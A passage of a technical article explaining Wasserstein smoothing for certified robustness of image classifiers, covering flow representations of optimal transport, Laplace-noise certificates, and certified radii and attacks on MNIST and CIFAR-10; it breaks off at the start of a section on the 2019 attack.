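Here δ0 and δn are zero, because no mass enters or leaves the row. Adding up the equations for the first i pixels cancels every flow except the last one:

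δi = (x1 + … + xi) − (x′1 + … + x′i)

The flow across a border therefore equals the decrease in the total mass to its left. Since the two rows of pixels determine these totals, only one list of flows turns x into x′.

For example, let x be (0.1, 0.5, 0.4, 0) and x′ be (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3).

| Border between pixels | Mass to the left in x | Mass to the left in x′ | Flow δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
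| 2 and 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 and 4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The second pixel starts with 0.5, loses 0.2 to the left and 0.1 to the right, and ends with 0.2, as it should. The L1 norm of the list is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6.

W1 cannot be smaller than this norm, because every transport plan sends the same net mass across a given border. A plan has a transport cost of exactly 0.6 only if it never sends mass across the same border in both directions. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) proves that in one dimension a plan that keeps the mass in its left-to-right order is optimal. In the example, this plan moves 0.2 from pixel 2 to pixel 1, 0.1 from pixel 2 to pixel 3, and 0.3 from pixel 3 to pixel 4. Mass crosses each border in only one direction, so the transport cost is 0.6.

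A different plan also has a total mass times distance of 0.6. It moves 0.2 from pixel 2 to pixel 1, 0.1 from pixel 2 to pixel 4, and 0.2 from pixel 3 to pixel 4. Both plans give the same three flows, because the list records how much mass crossed each border but not where it started or ended.

Levine and Feizi also describe a single row by the flows that turn a fixed reference row into it. If all the reference mass is on the first pixel, these flows are (0.9, 0.4, 0) for x and (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) for x′. Subtracting the first list from the second gives (−0.2, 0.1, 0.3), the flows in the table. Each row becomes a point, and the L1 distance between two points equals the W1 distance between their rows. A different reference row would shift all the points by the same amount and leave the distances unchanged.

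### Splitting long moves on a grid

In a two-dimensional image, mass can take many routes from one pixel to another, so cumulative sums no longer determine the flows. Levine and Feizi instead start from a result in Ling and Okada's *An Efficient Earth Mover's Distance Algorithm for Robust Histogram Comparison* (2007). Ling and Okada wanted a faster way to compute the distance between histograms, the tables of counts that computer vision programs use to describe shapes and image patches.

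The L1 ground distance counts horizontal and vertical steps, so splitting a long move into steps between adjacent pixels doesn't change the total of mass times distance. For example, moving 0.1 of the mass two pixels right and one pixel down adds 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 to the total, and so do three single-pixel steps that each carry 0.1. The two pixels along the way each receive 0.1 and pass on 0.1, so their values don't change. Mass that stays in place adds nothing to the total and needs no entry in the flow.

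A full transport plan between two images of n by m pixels has n²m² entries. A flow representation moves mass only between neighbouring pixels, so each pixel sends mass to at most four others and there are about 4nm variables. For MNIST, this reduces the number from 614,656 to 3,024. The number of equality conditions also halves, from two per pixel (matching its mass in each image) to one (outflow minus inflow equals the mass the pixel loses).

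Ling and Okada timed their algorithm on random two-dimensional histograms with up to 400 entries. Its running time grew roughly as the square of the number of entries, while the earlier algorithm's grew faster than the cube.

The 2006 conference version of Ling and Okada's *EMD-L1* credits earlier L1 formulations by Wesolowsky and by Cohen and Guibas. *Robust Sublinear Convergence Rates for Iterative Bregman Projections* (2026) traces the general flow formulation, which applies to networks of many shapes, to work by Beckmann in 1952. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) classifies it as a minimum-cost flow problem, in which goods are shipped through a network at the lowest total cost. Even so, *Particle picking with an earth mover's seminorm* (2026) still describes the program with one variable per pair of pixels as the typical way to compute the distance, and notes that many people use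 approximations because it is slow.

### Local flow plans and the map Δ

Ling and Okada's version has two nonnegative variables for each adjacent pair of pixels, one for each direction. Levine and Feizi replace them with a single net flow that can be positive or negative. The resulting local flow plan δ has one number for each of the (n − 1)m vertical pairs and n(m − 1) horizontal pairs, or about 2nm numbers. For MNIST, this gives 756 + 756 = 1,512.

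A positive vertical entry moves mass down, and a positive horizontal entry moves it right. The map Δ applies the plan to an image. At the pixel in row i and column j,

Δ(x, δ)i,j = xi,j + δᵛi−1,j − δᵛi,j + δʰi,j−1 − δʰi,j

where v marks vertical entries, h marks horizontal ones, and entries beyond the edge of the image are zero. Each amount leaves one pixel and enters another, so the total mass never changes.

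However, Δ(x, δ) need not be a valid image, because the formula allows a pixel to send more mass than it holds and end up negative. In return, local flow plans are additive:

Δ(Δ(x, δ), δ′) = Δ(x, δ + δ′)

Applying two plans one after the other, in either order, gives the same result as applying their sum once. Clipping negative values to zero would break this property. Suppose a pixel holding 0.1 sends 0.3 to its neighbour and then receives 0.3 back. Its value would fall to −0.2 and return to 0.1, but clipping raises the −0.2 to 0, so the pixel ends at 0.3.

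### Why the smallest flow equals W1

The central result is Lemma 1 of Levine and Feizi. For any two images x and x′ of mass 1, with W1 based on the L1 ground distance,

W1(x, x′) = min ‖δ‖₁ over all δ for which Δ(x, δ) = x′

At least one such δ always exists because the gains and losses over all pixels add up to zero and a path joins every pair of pixels, so a flow can move any surplus to a pixel that lacks mass. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) gives this reason and proves the equality for connected graphs in general.

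The first half of the lemma's proof shows that some local flow plan has a norm no larger than W1. Splitting the long moves of an optimal transport plan into steps between neighbours leaves the transport cost unchanged. Subtracting the mass going one way from the mass going the other way then gives the net flow between each adjacent pair. If amounts a and b travel in opposite directions, they add a + b to the transport cost, but the net flow has size |a − b|, which is never larger. The resulting flow plan δ still turns x into x′.

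The second half shows that no local flow plan has a norm smaller than W1. It takes any δ that turns x into x′ and constructs a transport plan whose cost is at most ‖δ‖₁. A pixel in δ may pass on mass that it didn't hold at the start, which a transport plan does not allow, so Ling and Okada merge flows. If a pixel receives 0.3 from its left neighbour and sends 0.2 to the pixel below, they move 0.2 directly from the left neighbour to the pixel below, and the middle pixel still receives the remaining 0.1. By the triangle inequality, a direct move is never longer than a detour, so merging cannot raise the cost. If the source and destination are the same pixel, the mass has returned to where it started and both flows are removed.

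Each merge removes at least one flow, so the process ends. Every pixel then only sends mass or only receives it. A pixel that must lose mass sends exactly its surplus, which cannot exceed what it holds, and all other mass stays in place. This is a valid transport plan, so W1 is at most its cost, which is at most ‖δ‖₁.

When Levine and Feizi restate Ling and Okada's program, they mistakenly reverse the sign of the mass condition relative to their own definition of Δ. The lemma still holds because reversing every flow leaves the L1 norm unchanged.

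### Loops leave the image unchanged

Two images determine δ completely when the pixels form a single row, but not when they form a grid, because mass on a grid can travel in a loop. Suppose that in a 2 × 2 image, 0.1 moves from the top left pixel to the top right, another 0.1 from there to the bottom right, and so on back to the start. Every pixel gains and loses 0.1, so the image stays the same, but all four entries of δ change.

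The next table shows four ways to move 0.2 of the mass from the top left pixel to the bottom right one. Positive numbers mean movement to the right or down.

| Route | Top pair | Right pair | Left pair | Bottom pair | ‖δ‖₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the top right | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Half each way | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Through the bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
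| Through the top right, plus a clockwise loop of 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

The first three plans have the same norm, as does every other split between the two routes. The loop in the last plan doubles the norm without changing the result.

We can confirm that no plan has a norm below 0.4 by assigning each pixel a value per unit of mass. *Optimal Transport in Economics* (2026) explains this equivalent view of W1 using prices, which cannot differ between places by more than the cost of moving goods between them. Let the value be 0 at the top left, 2 at the bottom right and 1 at the other two pixels. Moving one unit of mass between neighbours raises its value by at most 1, so the total rise can't exceed ‖δ‖₁. Moving 0.2 units from the top left to the bottom right raises the total value by 0.4, so ‖δ‖₁ is at least 0.4.

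To count the independent loops, compare the number of entries in δ with the number of conditions on them. There are 2nm − n − m adjacent pairs. Each of the nm pixels imposes one condition, but the last condition follows from the others because both images have mass 1. The number of free directions is therefore

(2nm − n − m) − (nm − 1) = (n − 1)(m − 1)

This is also the number of 2 × 2 blocks in the image. The loops around these blocks generate all the others. For example, adding the clockwise loops of two adjacent blocks cancels the flow along their shared side and leaves a loop around both. MNIST images have 27 × 27 = 729 independent loops, so 729 of the 1,512 dimensions of flow space have no effect on the image. For a single row, the formula gives zero, so δ is unique.

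An MNIST image therefore corresponds to a 729-dimensional set of lists, each measured from a fixed reference image. The L1 distance between two lists is only an upper bound on the W1 distance between the images they describe. For example, the first and third plans in the table are 0.8 apart, although applying them to the same image gives identical results. But for any list that describes x, additivity and Lemma 1 guarantee that some list describing x′ is at an L1 distance of exactly W1(x, x′). The robustness theorem for noise in flow space requires only that one such list exists.

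Several flows can be optimal, so algorithms that compute flows have to choose among them. Ling and Okada use the fact that at least one optimal flow has no loops. Its links form a tree, so on MNIST it uses at most 783 of the 1,512 pairs of adjacent pixels. Essid and Solomon (2017), in *Quadratically-Regularized Optimal Transport on Graphs*, add a small multiple of the squared flows to the cost, which makes the solution unique. In the 2 × 2 example, this selects the flow that sends half the mass each way. They prove that if the multiple is small enough, the selected flow is also optimal for the original problem.

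Essid and Solomon knew of no version of Sinkhorn scaling for flows on general graphs. *Robust Sublinear Convergence Rates for Iterative Bregman Projections* has since introduced one, called flow-Sinkhorn, which adds an entropy term to the flows instead of to the transport plan. These methods compute the flow differently but don't change the equality in Lemma 1.

### Why straight-line distance does not fit the grid

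With the L2 ground distance, the L1 norm of the smallest flow on this grid can exceed W1, because a diagonal move of length √2 is replaced by two steps of total length 2. Changing the weight of a step doesn't help, because a horizontal or vertical move of one pixel must still have weight 1.

Adding diagonal links fixes that move but not the others. A move of two pixels right and one down has a straight-line length of √5, or about 2.24, but a horizontal step plus a diagonal step has a length of about 2.41. *On the Computation of Kantorovich-Wasserstein Distances between 2D-Histograms* (Bassetti, Gualandi and Veneroni, 2018) shows that an exact version needs a link from each pixel to every other pixel it can reach in a straight line without passing through a third. As images grow, the number of links approaches 6/π², or about 61%, of the number of entries in a full transport plan, so the flow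 representation loses most of its size advantage.

Adding a few directions gives a good approximation. The error bounds of Bassetti and colleagues imply that the flow overstates the distance by at most about 8% with eight neighbours per pixel and under 3% with sixteen. Levine and Feizi multiply a radius by 1/√2, or about 0.71, to convert it to the L2 ground distance. With eight neighbours, the factor would be about 0.92. On MNIST, however, δ would grow from 1,512 entries to 2,970, and each new entry would need its own noise, so the certified radii would not necessarily increase.

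### Colour images

For a colour image, Levine and Feizi use a separate local flow plan for each of the red, green and blue channels. Mass stays within its channel, so the transport problem splits into three independent ones.

Lemma 1 applies to images of mass 1, but each colour channel holds only part of the image's mass. Levine and Feizi therefore scale each channel up to mass 1, apply the lemma, and scale the resulting flows back down. If the red channel holds 40% of the mass and an attacker moves 0.1 of the image's mass by one pixel within that channel, the scaled channel has a W1 of 0.25. Multiplying by 0.4 gives the original 0.1. The W1 distance between two colour images is the smallest L1 norm of the three channels' flows taken together.

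A CIFAR-10 image has 1,984 adjacent pairs of pixels and 961 independent loops in each of its three channels, so its flow space has 5,952 dimensions. Flows in a 2,883-dimensional subspace leave the image unchanged.

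## How does Laplace noise in flow space yield a certificate?

Wasserstein smoothing adds Laplace noise to the flow between every pair of adjacent pixels, then takes a vote over the classifier's predictions on the noisy copies. An attacker who stays within Wasserstein distance ρ of the original image shifts the flows by at most ρ in the L1 norm, and Laplace noise limits how much such a shift can change the vote. This limit comes from *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the first certified defence that worked on ImageNet.

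### How much a shift can change the vote

Laplace noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ has a density at t proportional to exp(−√2|t|/σ). Shifting the noise by a changes this to exp(−√2|t − a|/σ). Since |t| and |t − a| differ by at most |a|, the two densities differ by at most a factor of exp(√2|a|/σ) at every t. For Gaussian noise, the ratio of the two densities grows without bound in the tails.

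When every entry of a list gets independent noise, the densities multiply and the exponents add. Shifting the whole list by a vector of L1 norm ρ therefore changes the density at any point by at most a factor of exp(√2ρ/σ). The probability of an event is the density added up over its points, so it changes by at most the same factor.

For example, with σ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.005 the factor is about 2.03, so a class that gets 90% of the votes before the shift gets at least 44% afterwards, and a class with 4% gets at most about 8%.

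In general, let pA be the share of the leading class and pB the share of the runner-up. The shift can lower pA by the factor and raise pB by the same factor, so the leading class is sure to stay ahead if

pA > exp(2√2ρ/σ) · pB

The argument also covers a base classifier that gives each class a score between 0 and 1 instead of voting for one class. Lecuyer and colleagues show this by writing the average score as the integral, over all thresholds t from 0 to 1, of the probability that the score exceeds t. The limit applies to each of these probabilities, so it also applies to the average.

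The paper takes the idea from differential privacy, which adds noise to a database's answers so that no answer depends much on any one record. It treats the image as the database and the pixels as the records. An attack of size L can change the probability of any noisy outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε = √2L/σ. A later formula in the paper, for the radius (the largest attack a prediction can withstand), omits the √2. If σ still means the standard deviation there, that formula overstates the radius by 41%.

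Levine and Feizi write the noise as Laplace(0, σ). The second number in this notation is usually the scale, which equals the standard deviation divided by √2, but their table headings and the √2 in their constants show that σ is the standard deviation. Someone who reimplements the method with a library function that expects the scale should therefore pass σ/√2.

The guarantee is valid but loose, as Cohen and colleagues pointed out in 2019. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) later improved certified accuracy in L1 considerably.

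### From flows back to images

Let f be the base classifier and Δ(x, δ′) the image that results from applying the flows δ′ to x. The smoothed classifier f̄ is the average

f̄(x) = E[ f(Δ(x, δ′)) ]

over random flows δ′ whose entries are independent Laplace noise with standard deviation σ. Theorem 1 of Levine and Feizi concerns an image x of mass 1 whose leading class is i. If

f̄i(x) ≥ exp(2√2ρ/σ) · f̄j(x) for every other class j,

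then class i scores at least as high as every other class on all images x̃ with W1(x, x̃) ≤ ρ, where W1 uses the L1 ground distance. The theorem allows a tie at the limit, which a strict inequality in the condition would rule out.

The proof describes both images as flows from a common starting image, so that the L1 guarantee applies.

1. Take the evenly grey image u as the reference and choose any list of flows δx that turns u into x. Define a new classifier on lists of flows, fflow(δ) = f(Δ(u, δ)), which builds the image that a list describes and passes it to f.
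2. Let x̃ be an attacked image with W1(x, x̃) ≤ ρ. By Lemma 1, some list δ* turns x into x̃ and has an L1 norm of exactly W1(x, x̃).
3. Describe x̃ by the list δx + δ*. Flows are additive, so applying this list to u gives x first and then x̃. The lists for x and x̃ differ by δ*, so their L1 distance is at most ρ.
4. Additivity also gives Δ(u, δx + δ′) = Δ(x, δ′) for any noise δ′. Smoothing fflow at the point δx therefore gives f̄(x), and smoothing it at δx + δ* gives f̄(x̃).
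5. Apply the L1 guarantee to fflow at these two points. Its condition and conclusion, rewritten in terms of f̄, are those of the theorem.

An image of two pixels has only one flow, so each step uses single numbers. Let u be (0.5, 0.5) and x be (0.7, 0.3). Moving 0.2 to the left turns u into x, so δx = −0.2. An attacker who moves 0.01 to the right changes x to (0.69, 0.31), whose flow from u is −0.19. The two flows differ by 0.01, which is also the Wasserstein distance between the two images. If the noise is 0.05, adding it to δx gives −0.15, and applying that flow to u gives (0.65, 0.35). Applying the noise directly to x gives the same image.

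On a grid, many lists describe the same image, and their scores are identical because they give the same image for every draw of the noise. Two of these lists can be 0.8 apart, and with σ = 0.01 the L1 guarantee alone would allow their scores to differ by a factor of exp(113). Because the scores are identical, the proof can start from any list for x and use whichever list for x̃ lies closest to it.

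The reference image is also arbitrary. The defence applies random flows to the image it receives and never has to compute δx or δ*, which appear only in the proof.

A noisy copy can contain negative pixel values. The proof still holds because it only requires f to return scores between 0 and 1 for every grid of real numbers. The original and attacked images are still ordinary images, and only the noisy copies used in the vote can have pixel values outside the usual range.

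A developer could clip the noisy copies to the range from 0 to 1 before passing them to the network, since the clipping would then be part of f. But limiting the noise so that pixels never become negative would break the proof, because the noise distribution would depend on the image.

For colour images, Levine and Feizi add independent noise to the flows in each channel. The same proof, with the same constant, works for the combined list of flows. The noise leaves the totals of red, green and blue unchanged.

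### Training, prediction and certification

To make a noisy copy, the program scales the image to a total mass of 1, draws one number from a Laplace distribution for each pair of adjacent pixels, and uses each number as the flow of mass between the two pixels.

The developer trains the base classifier on images with the same kind of noise as in the vote. Levine and Feizi used the network architectures of Wong and colleagues and the standard cross-entropy loss. In each pass through the training data, they used every image once, with one draw of noise. To save time, they shared each draw among all 128 images in a batch, as Lecuyer and colleagues had suggested.

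Such shortcuts cannot invalidate a certificate, because the theorem holds however the network was trained. They can only affect how often the network labels noisy images correctly. Training without noise is also valid in principle, but Lecuyer and colleagues report that it gave them almost no certified accuracy.

To predict a class, the program runs the base classifier on 10,000 noisy copies of the image and counts the votes. It then applies the test of Cohen and colleagues to the two leading classes, which calculates the probability of a split this uneven if both were equally common. If the probability is above 5%, the program abstains. When only two classes receive votes, the winner needs about 5,100 of the 10,000.

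To certify an image, the program follows the two-batch procedure of Cohen and colleagues. It classifies 1,000 noisy copies to guess the leading class i, then 10,000 fresh ones to compute p, a 95% confidence lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy is classified as i. If p is at most one half, the program abstains.

A wrong guess in the first batch rarely leads to a false certificate. If the guessed class isn't actually the most common one, its true share is at most one half, so the program certifies it only when the lower bound on that share is too high. Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of a false certificate is therefore no greater than the failure rate of that one bound.

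The theorem also requires the runner-up's share of the votes. Levine and Feizi replace it with 1 − p, the most that all other classes can have together, so they need only one bound. This makes the certified radius smaller when the other votes are spread over several classes. If the leading class truly had 45% of the votes and no other class more than 15%, the theorem would certify a positive radius, but the program would abstain.

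Setting p = exp(2√2ρ/σ) · (1 − p) and solving for ρ gives the certified radius for the L1 ground distance:

ρ = σ/(2√2) · ln(p/(1 − p))

Dividing by √2, a step that the published version of Levine and Feizi proves formally, converts this to the straight-line distance that the attacks use. The result is the radius they report:

ρ₂ = (σ/4) · ln(p/(1 − p))

### A worked radius and its ceiling

If σ = 0.01 and p = 0.995, the ratio p/(1 − p) is 199, and its natural logarithm is about 5.29. With straight-line distance, the radius is 0.0025 × 5.29, or about 0.0132. With L1, it is about 0.0187. On an average MNIST digit, an attacker limited to a radius of 0.0132 can move about 1.35 fully white pixels by one position.

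The next table gives the radius for several vote counts with σ = 0.01 and 10,000 copies.

| Votes for the leading class | Lower bound p | Radius, L1 ground distance | Radius, straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.9997 | 0.0287 | 0.0203 |
| 9,962 | 0.9950 | 0.0187 | 0.0132 |
| 9,900 | 0.9882 | 0.0157 | 0.0111 |
| 9,000 | 0.8949 | 0.0076 | 0.0054 |

The top row gives the largest radius that any image can be certified for at this noise level. It applies when all n copies agree, in which case the lower bound is α^(1/n), where α is the permitted failure rate. With α = 0.05 and n = 10,000, the bound is about 0.9997 and the radius is 0.0203, or about twice σ.

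Using more noisy copies of each image raises the maximum certifiable radius slowly, because the radius depends on the logarithm of 1 − p. Ten times as many copies would raise the maximum from 0.020 to 0.026, and doubling it to 0.040 would take about 33 million copies per image. The maximum also grows in proportion to the noise scale σ, but more noise makes the base classifier wrong more often, which lowers p.

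The binomial bound gives a higher ceiling here. Lecuyer and colleagues instead bounded the average score of every class, for example with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average strays from the true average. For ten classes, 10,000 copies and 95% confidence, that inequality allows an error of 0.017 in each score. Even with unanimous votes, the ceiling would be about 0.010, half of what the binomial bound gives.

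*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) improves this step further with a randomized version of the binomial bound that yields strictly stronger certificates. It also gives procedures that stop sampling once there are enough votes to decide whether an image is robust at a chosen radius. Both methods depend only on the vote counts, so they should also work for flow noise.

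The 95% confidence level is low for a security guarantee. It applies to each image separately, so up to 500 certificates could be false on average over the 10,000 MNIST test images, compared with ten at the 99.9% level used by Cohen and colleagues. The real number is probably much smaller, because a lower bound that is slightly too high does not necessarily mean that an adversarial example lies inside the radius, and the looseness of the Laplace guarantee adds a margin. Raising the confidence to 99.9% would have reduced the certified radii only slightly. With σ = 0.01, the radius for 9,962 votes would drop from 0.0132 to 0.0127 and the ceiling from 0.0203 to 0.0182.

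### What the noise does to an image

At the same σ, Laplace noise in flow space changes individual pixels more than Laplace noise in pixel space does. A pixel away from the edge has four neighbours and gains or loses mass through four independent noisy flows, so its value has variance 4σ² and standard deviation 2σ. With σ = 0.01, this standard deviation is about 2.0 in ordinary pixel values on an average MNIST digit, or twice the difference between black and white. The baseline, Laplace smoothing in pixel space, gives 1.0.

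Much of the flow noise cancels over larger areas. Levine and Feizi consider the total brightness of a square patch of k × k pixels, which could show, for example, whether part of a digit is there. A flow between two pixels inside the patch doesn't change this total, because it adds to one pixel the amount it subtracts from the other. Only the 4k flows across the patch's border change the total, so its variance is 4kσ². With pixel noise, all k² pixels contribute and the variance is k²σ².

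Flow noise therefore has lower variance when k is greater than 4, equal variance at k = 4, and higher variance when k is less than 4. The table gives the standard deviation of the patch total as a percentage of the image's mass, for a 28 by 28 image with σ = 0.01. The patch touches the edge of the image only in the last row.

| Patch | Flow noise (%) | Pixel noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
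| 4 × 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 7 × 7 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| 14 × 14 | 7.5 | 14.0 |
| 28 × 28 (whole image) | 0 | 28.0 |

This comparison holds σ fixed, but the two methods certify different radii at the same σ. With equal vote shares, the baseline needs √2 times as much noise to match the straight-line radius of Wasserstein smoothing. The variance of its patch total is then 2k²σ², so flow noise gives a lower variance for every patch larger than 2 × 2. For the L1 ground distance, the baseline needs twice the noise, and flow noise gives a lower variance for every patch larger than one pixel.

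The cancellation is stronger on a one-dimensional signal. A segment has only two ends, so the variance of its total is 2σ² regardless of its length, whereas with independent noise on each value the variance grows with the length.

The covariance of the noise extends the calculation from patches to any pattern. Write the noise in the image as η = Aδ′, where the matrix A has one row per pixel and one column per adjacent pair. Each column has −1 for the pixel that loses mass, +1 for the pixel that gains it, and 0 elsewhere. The entries of δ′ are independent with variance σ², so

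Cov(η) = A(σ²I)Aᵀ = σ²AAᵀ

The diagonal entry of AAᵀ for a pixel counts the flows that touch it, which is 4 inside the image, 3 along an edge and 2 in a corner. Two adjacent pixels share one flow, which enters them with opposite signs, so their entry is −1. All other entries are 0. Graph theorists call this matrix the graph Laplacian of the grid. (The Laplace distribution plays no part in this. Any independent noise with the same variance on each flow gives the same covariance.)

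Now let a feature of the image be a weighted sum of its pixels, with weight ci on pixel i. The variance that flow noise adds to it is

σ² · Σ (ci − cj)², summed over all adjacent pairs i and j

The noise thus affects a feature only where its weights change between adjacent pixels. For a patch total, the weights are 1 inside and 0 outside, so each of the 4k border pairs adds 1 to the sum. For the total brightness of the image, all the weights are equal, so the variance is zero. A checkerboard with weights of +1 and −1 is the other extreme, since every pair adds 4. On MNIST this gives a variance of 6,048σ², nearly eight times the 784σ² from pixel noise.

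The eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian split an image into wave patterns, from coarse to fine. Pixel noise has the same variance, σ², in every pattern when each pattern's squared weights add up to 1. Flow noise has a variance of about 0.013σ² in the coarsest pattern, a single half-wave across the 28 pixels, and almost 8σ² in the finest. Its average variance over all 784 patterns is about 3.9σ², so it adds more noise in total than pixel noise but puts most of it into fine detail. Flow noise is weaker than pixel noise on only 77 patterns, or 158 if we compare the methods at equal straight-line radius.

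Those few coarse patterns seem to be the ones that matter for recognizing digits. With σ = 0.01, Levine and Feizi's base classifier correctly labelled 95.0% of single noisy MNIST images under flow noise, compared with 89.3% under pixel noise. They offer the patch calculation as a plausible explanation but did not test it separately. If this explanation is right, the advantage should shrink on tasks where the label depends on fine texture, because flow noise hides texture more thoroughly than pixel noise of the same σ.

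## How large are the certified radii, and how far do they fall below the attacks?

In Levine and Feizi's best settings, Wasserstein smoothing certified half of the MNIST test images at a radius of 0.0132 and half of the CIFAR-10 test images at 0.000223. The 2019 attack needed a radius roughly a hundred times larger than the certified one to fool the smoothed MNIST classifier. Much of that gap probably comes from the weakness of the attack. More accurate attacks break undefended networks at about ten times the certified radius on MNIST and less than five times on CIFAR-10, although nobody seems to have tried them on a smoothed classifier.

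### Certified radii on MNIST

Levine and Feizi tested Wasserstein smoothing, which uses flow noise, and a baseline that uses independent pixel noise, at seven noise levels. For each setting they report the median certified radius, which is the largest radius at which at least half of the test images are correctly classified and certified. The radii are for the straight-line ground distance, and each image's radius holds with 95% confidence.

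| σ | Accuracy, flow / pixel noise (%) | Accuracy on one noisy copy, flow / pixel noise (%) | Median certified radius, flow noise | Median certified radius, pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 98.71 / 98.87 | 97.94 / 97.47 | 0.0101 | 0.0062 |
| 0.01 | 97.98 / 97.44 | 94.95 / 89.32 | 0.0132 | 0.0053 |
| 0.02 | 93.99 / 91.11 | 79.72 / 67.08 | 0.0095 | 0.0030 |
| 0.05 | 74.22 / 61.44 | 43.67 / 33.80 | 0 | 0 |
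| 0.1 | 49.41 / 34.92 | 30.26 / 25.56 | 0 | N/A |
| 0.2 | 31.80 / 24.02 | 25.13 / 22.85 | N/A | N/A |
| 0.5 | 22.58 / 22.57 | 22.67 / 22.70 | N/A | N/A |

"N/A" means that more than half of the images had no certificate for the correct class. The zero at σ = 0.1 seems inconsistent with that definition, because the classifier labelled only 49.41% of the images correctly. Levine and Feizi may have counted abstentions as certificates of radius zero. Neither entry shows any protection for the median image.

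The radius peaks because it is proportional to σ times a logarithm that grows with the leading class's share of the votes. The median radius corresponds to a lower bound on that share of 0.995 at σ = 0.01, but only 0.87 at σ = 0.02. Doubling σ therefore shrinks the median radius, because the logarithm falls by more than half, from 5.3 to 1.9.

At σ = 0.005, the number of noisy copies limits the certified radius. The median radius of 0.0101 is the most that 10,000 copies can certify at this noise level, so for at least half of the images, the classifier must have labelled every copy correctly. If it still labelled every copy correctly, 100,000 copies would raise the median to 0.0130 and a million would raise it to 0.0159. At σ = 0.01, some copies of the median image are already misclassified, and even unlimited copies would raise the median only to about 0.014. With enough copies, the lower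 noise level might therefore give both the larger radius and the higher accuracy.

Pixel-space Laplace smoothing does best at the lowest noise level, with a median radius of 0.0062, less than half the best radius for flow noise. Reducing the noise further could not have helped much, because at σ = 0.0025 the largest radius this baseline can certify with 10,000 noisy copies is 0.0036. A level between 0.005 and 0.01 might have done slightly better than either.

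At equal noise and equal vote shares, flow noise would give a radius √2 (about 1.41) times as large as pixel noise. The measured ratio at σ = 0.01 is 2.5. The remaining factor of about 1.76 comes from higher vote shares under flow noise, where the lower bound on the median image's share is 0.995, compared with 0.95 under pixel noise.

Voting recovers much of the accuracy lost to noise. At σ = 0.05, the base classifier labels 43.67% of noisy copies correctly, while the smoothed classifier labels 74.22% of images correctly. But a certificate requires the winning class to get more than half the votes, and a class can win with far less.

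At best, the certificate covers moving about 1.4 white pixels by one position. The radius would have to be about 76 times larger to cover shifting the whole digit by one pixel, and about 38 times larger to cover rotating it by five degrees, for which Hu, Salman and colleagues measured an average distance of 0.5.

### Certified radii on CIFAR-10

For colour images, Levine and Feizi used much lower noise levels. The last column below, calculated from their radii, gives the lower bound on the vote share that each median radius requires.

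| σ | Accuracy (%) | Abstained (%) | Accuracy on one noisy copy (%) | Median certified radius | Vote share at the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 87.01 | 0.24 | 86.02 | 0.000101 | 0.9997 |
| 0.0001 | 83.39 | 0.42 | 82.08 | 0.000179 | 0.9992 |
| 0.0002 | 77.57 | 0.66 | 75.46 | 0.000223 | 0.989 |
| 0.0005 | 68.75 | 1.01 | 65.12 | 0.000209 | 0.84 |
| 0.001 | 61.65 | 1.77 | 57.03 | 0.000127 | 0.62 |

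The noise level that gives the best radius lowers accuracy far more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. An undefended CIFAR-10 network labels 94.8% of clean images correctly, and smoothing at σ = 0.0002 lowers that by about 17 percentage points. On MNIST, smoothing at σ = 0.01 lowers accuracy by about one point. Halving the CIFAR-10 noise to σ = 0.0001 would recover almost six of the 17 points and keep 80% of the radius.

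Within the best median certified radius, an attacker can move about 0.32 of one fully bright colour value by one position on an average CIFAR-10 image, or roughly two thirds of an average value. On the usual 0–255 brightness scale, the attacker could lower one colour value by 82 levels and raise its neighbour by 82. Shifting the whole image by one pixel would take about 4,500 times that radius.

The MNIST radius is 59 times the CIFAR-10 radius, but most of the difference comes from the scaling, since an average CIFAR-10 image holds about 14 times as much brightness as an average digit. Measured in units of full brightness, the MNIST certificate is only about four times as large (1.35 compared with 0.32). Levine and Feizi add that undefended networks are much easier to attack on CIFAR-10.

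They did not report the pixel-noise baseline on CIFAR-10, so the measured advantage of flow noise rests on handwritten digits alone.

### Attacking a classifier that votes

Levine and Feizi also attacked their smoothed classifiers with projected Sinkhorn. They used Wong and colleagues' settings but had to change how the attack computes its gradient.

The attack relies on how a tiny change to each pixel affects the classifier's score. This is hard to measure from a count of votes, because almost every noisy copy keeps its label when a pixel changes slightly, so the count usually stays the same and its gradient is zero.

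Levine and Feizi therefore computed gradients on a softened version of the classifier. For each noisy copy, the network produces a raw score for every class, and the softmax function converts these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The softened classifier averages these numbers over all copies instead of counting each copy's vote. Suppose the softmax gives one copy 0.60 for "3" and 0.40 for "8", and a small change to the image shifts these to 0.55 and 0.45. The copy still votes for "3", but the number it contributes to the average for "3" falls by 0.05, so the attacker can see that the change was in a useful direction.

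The technique came from work on smoothed classifiers by Hadi Salman and others, who also computed each gradient from 128 noisy copies. After each gradient step and projection, Levine and Feizi ran the actual voting classifier on 10,000 noisy copies of the new image. The attack succeeded as soon as that classifier returned a wrong label or abstained. In a full run of 200 steps on one MNIST image, these checks alone take two million evaluations of the base classifier. On CIFAR-10, they attacked a random sample of 1,000 of the 10,000 test images.

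The repeated checks make the defence look somewhat weaker than it is. Each check draws new noise, so an image close to a tie can fail one by chance. If an image had a 1% chance of failing each check, it would have an 87% chance of failing at least one of 200. Levine and Feizi therefore describe their accuracy figures as a lower bound on the true accuracy under attack, though the bound applies only to this attack.

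The gradient estimate may also have weakened the attack. An average over 128 copies is noisy, and the 2019 attack uses only the gradient's sign, so a pixel that hardly affects the score moves by the full step in a nearly random direction.

### The gap under the 2019 attack
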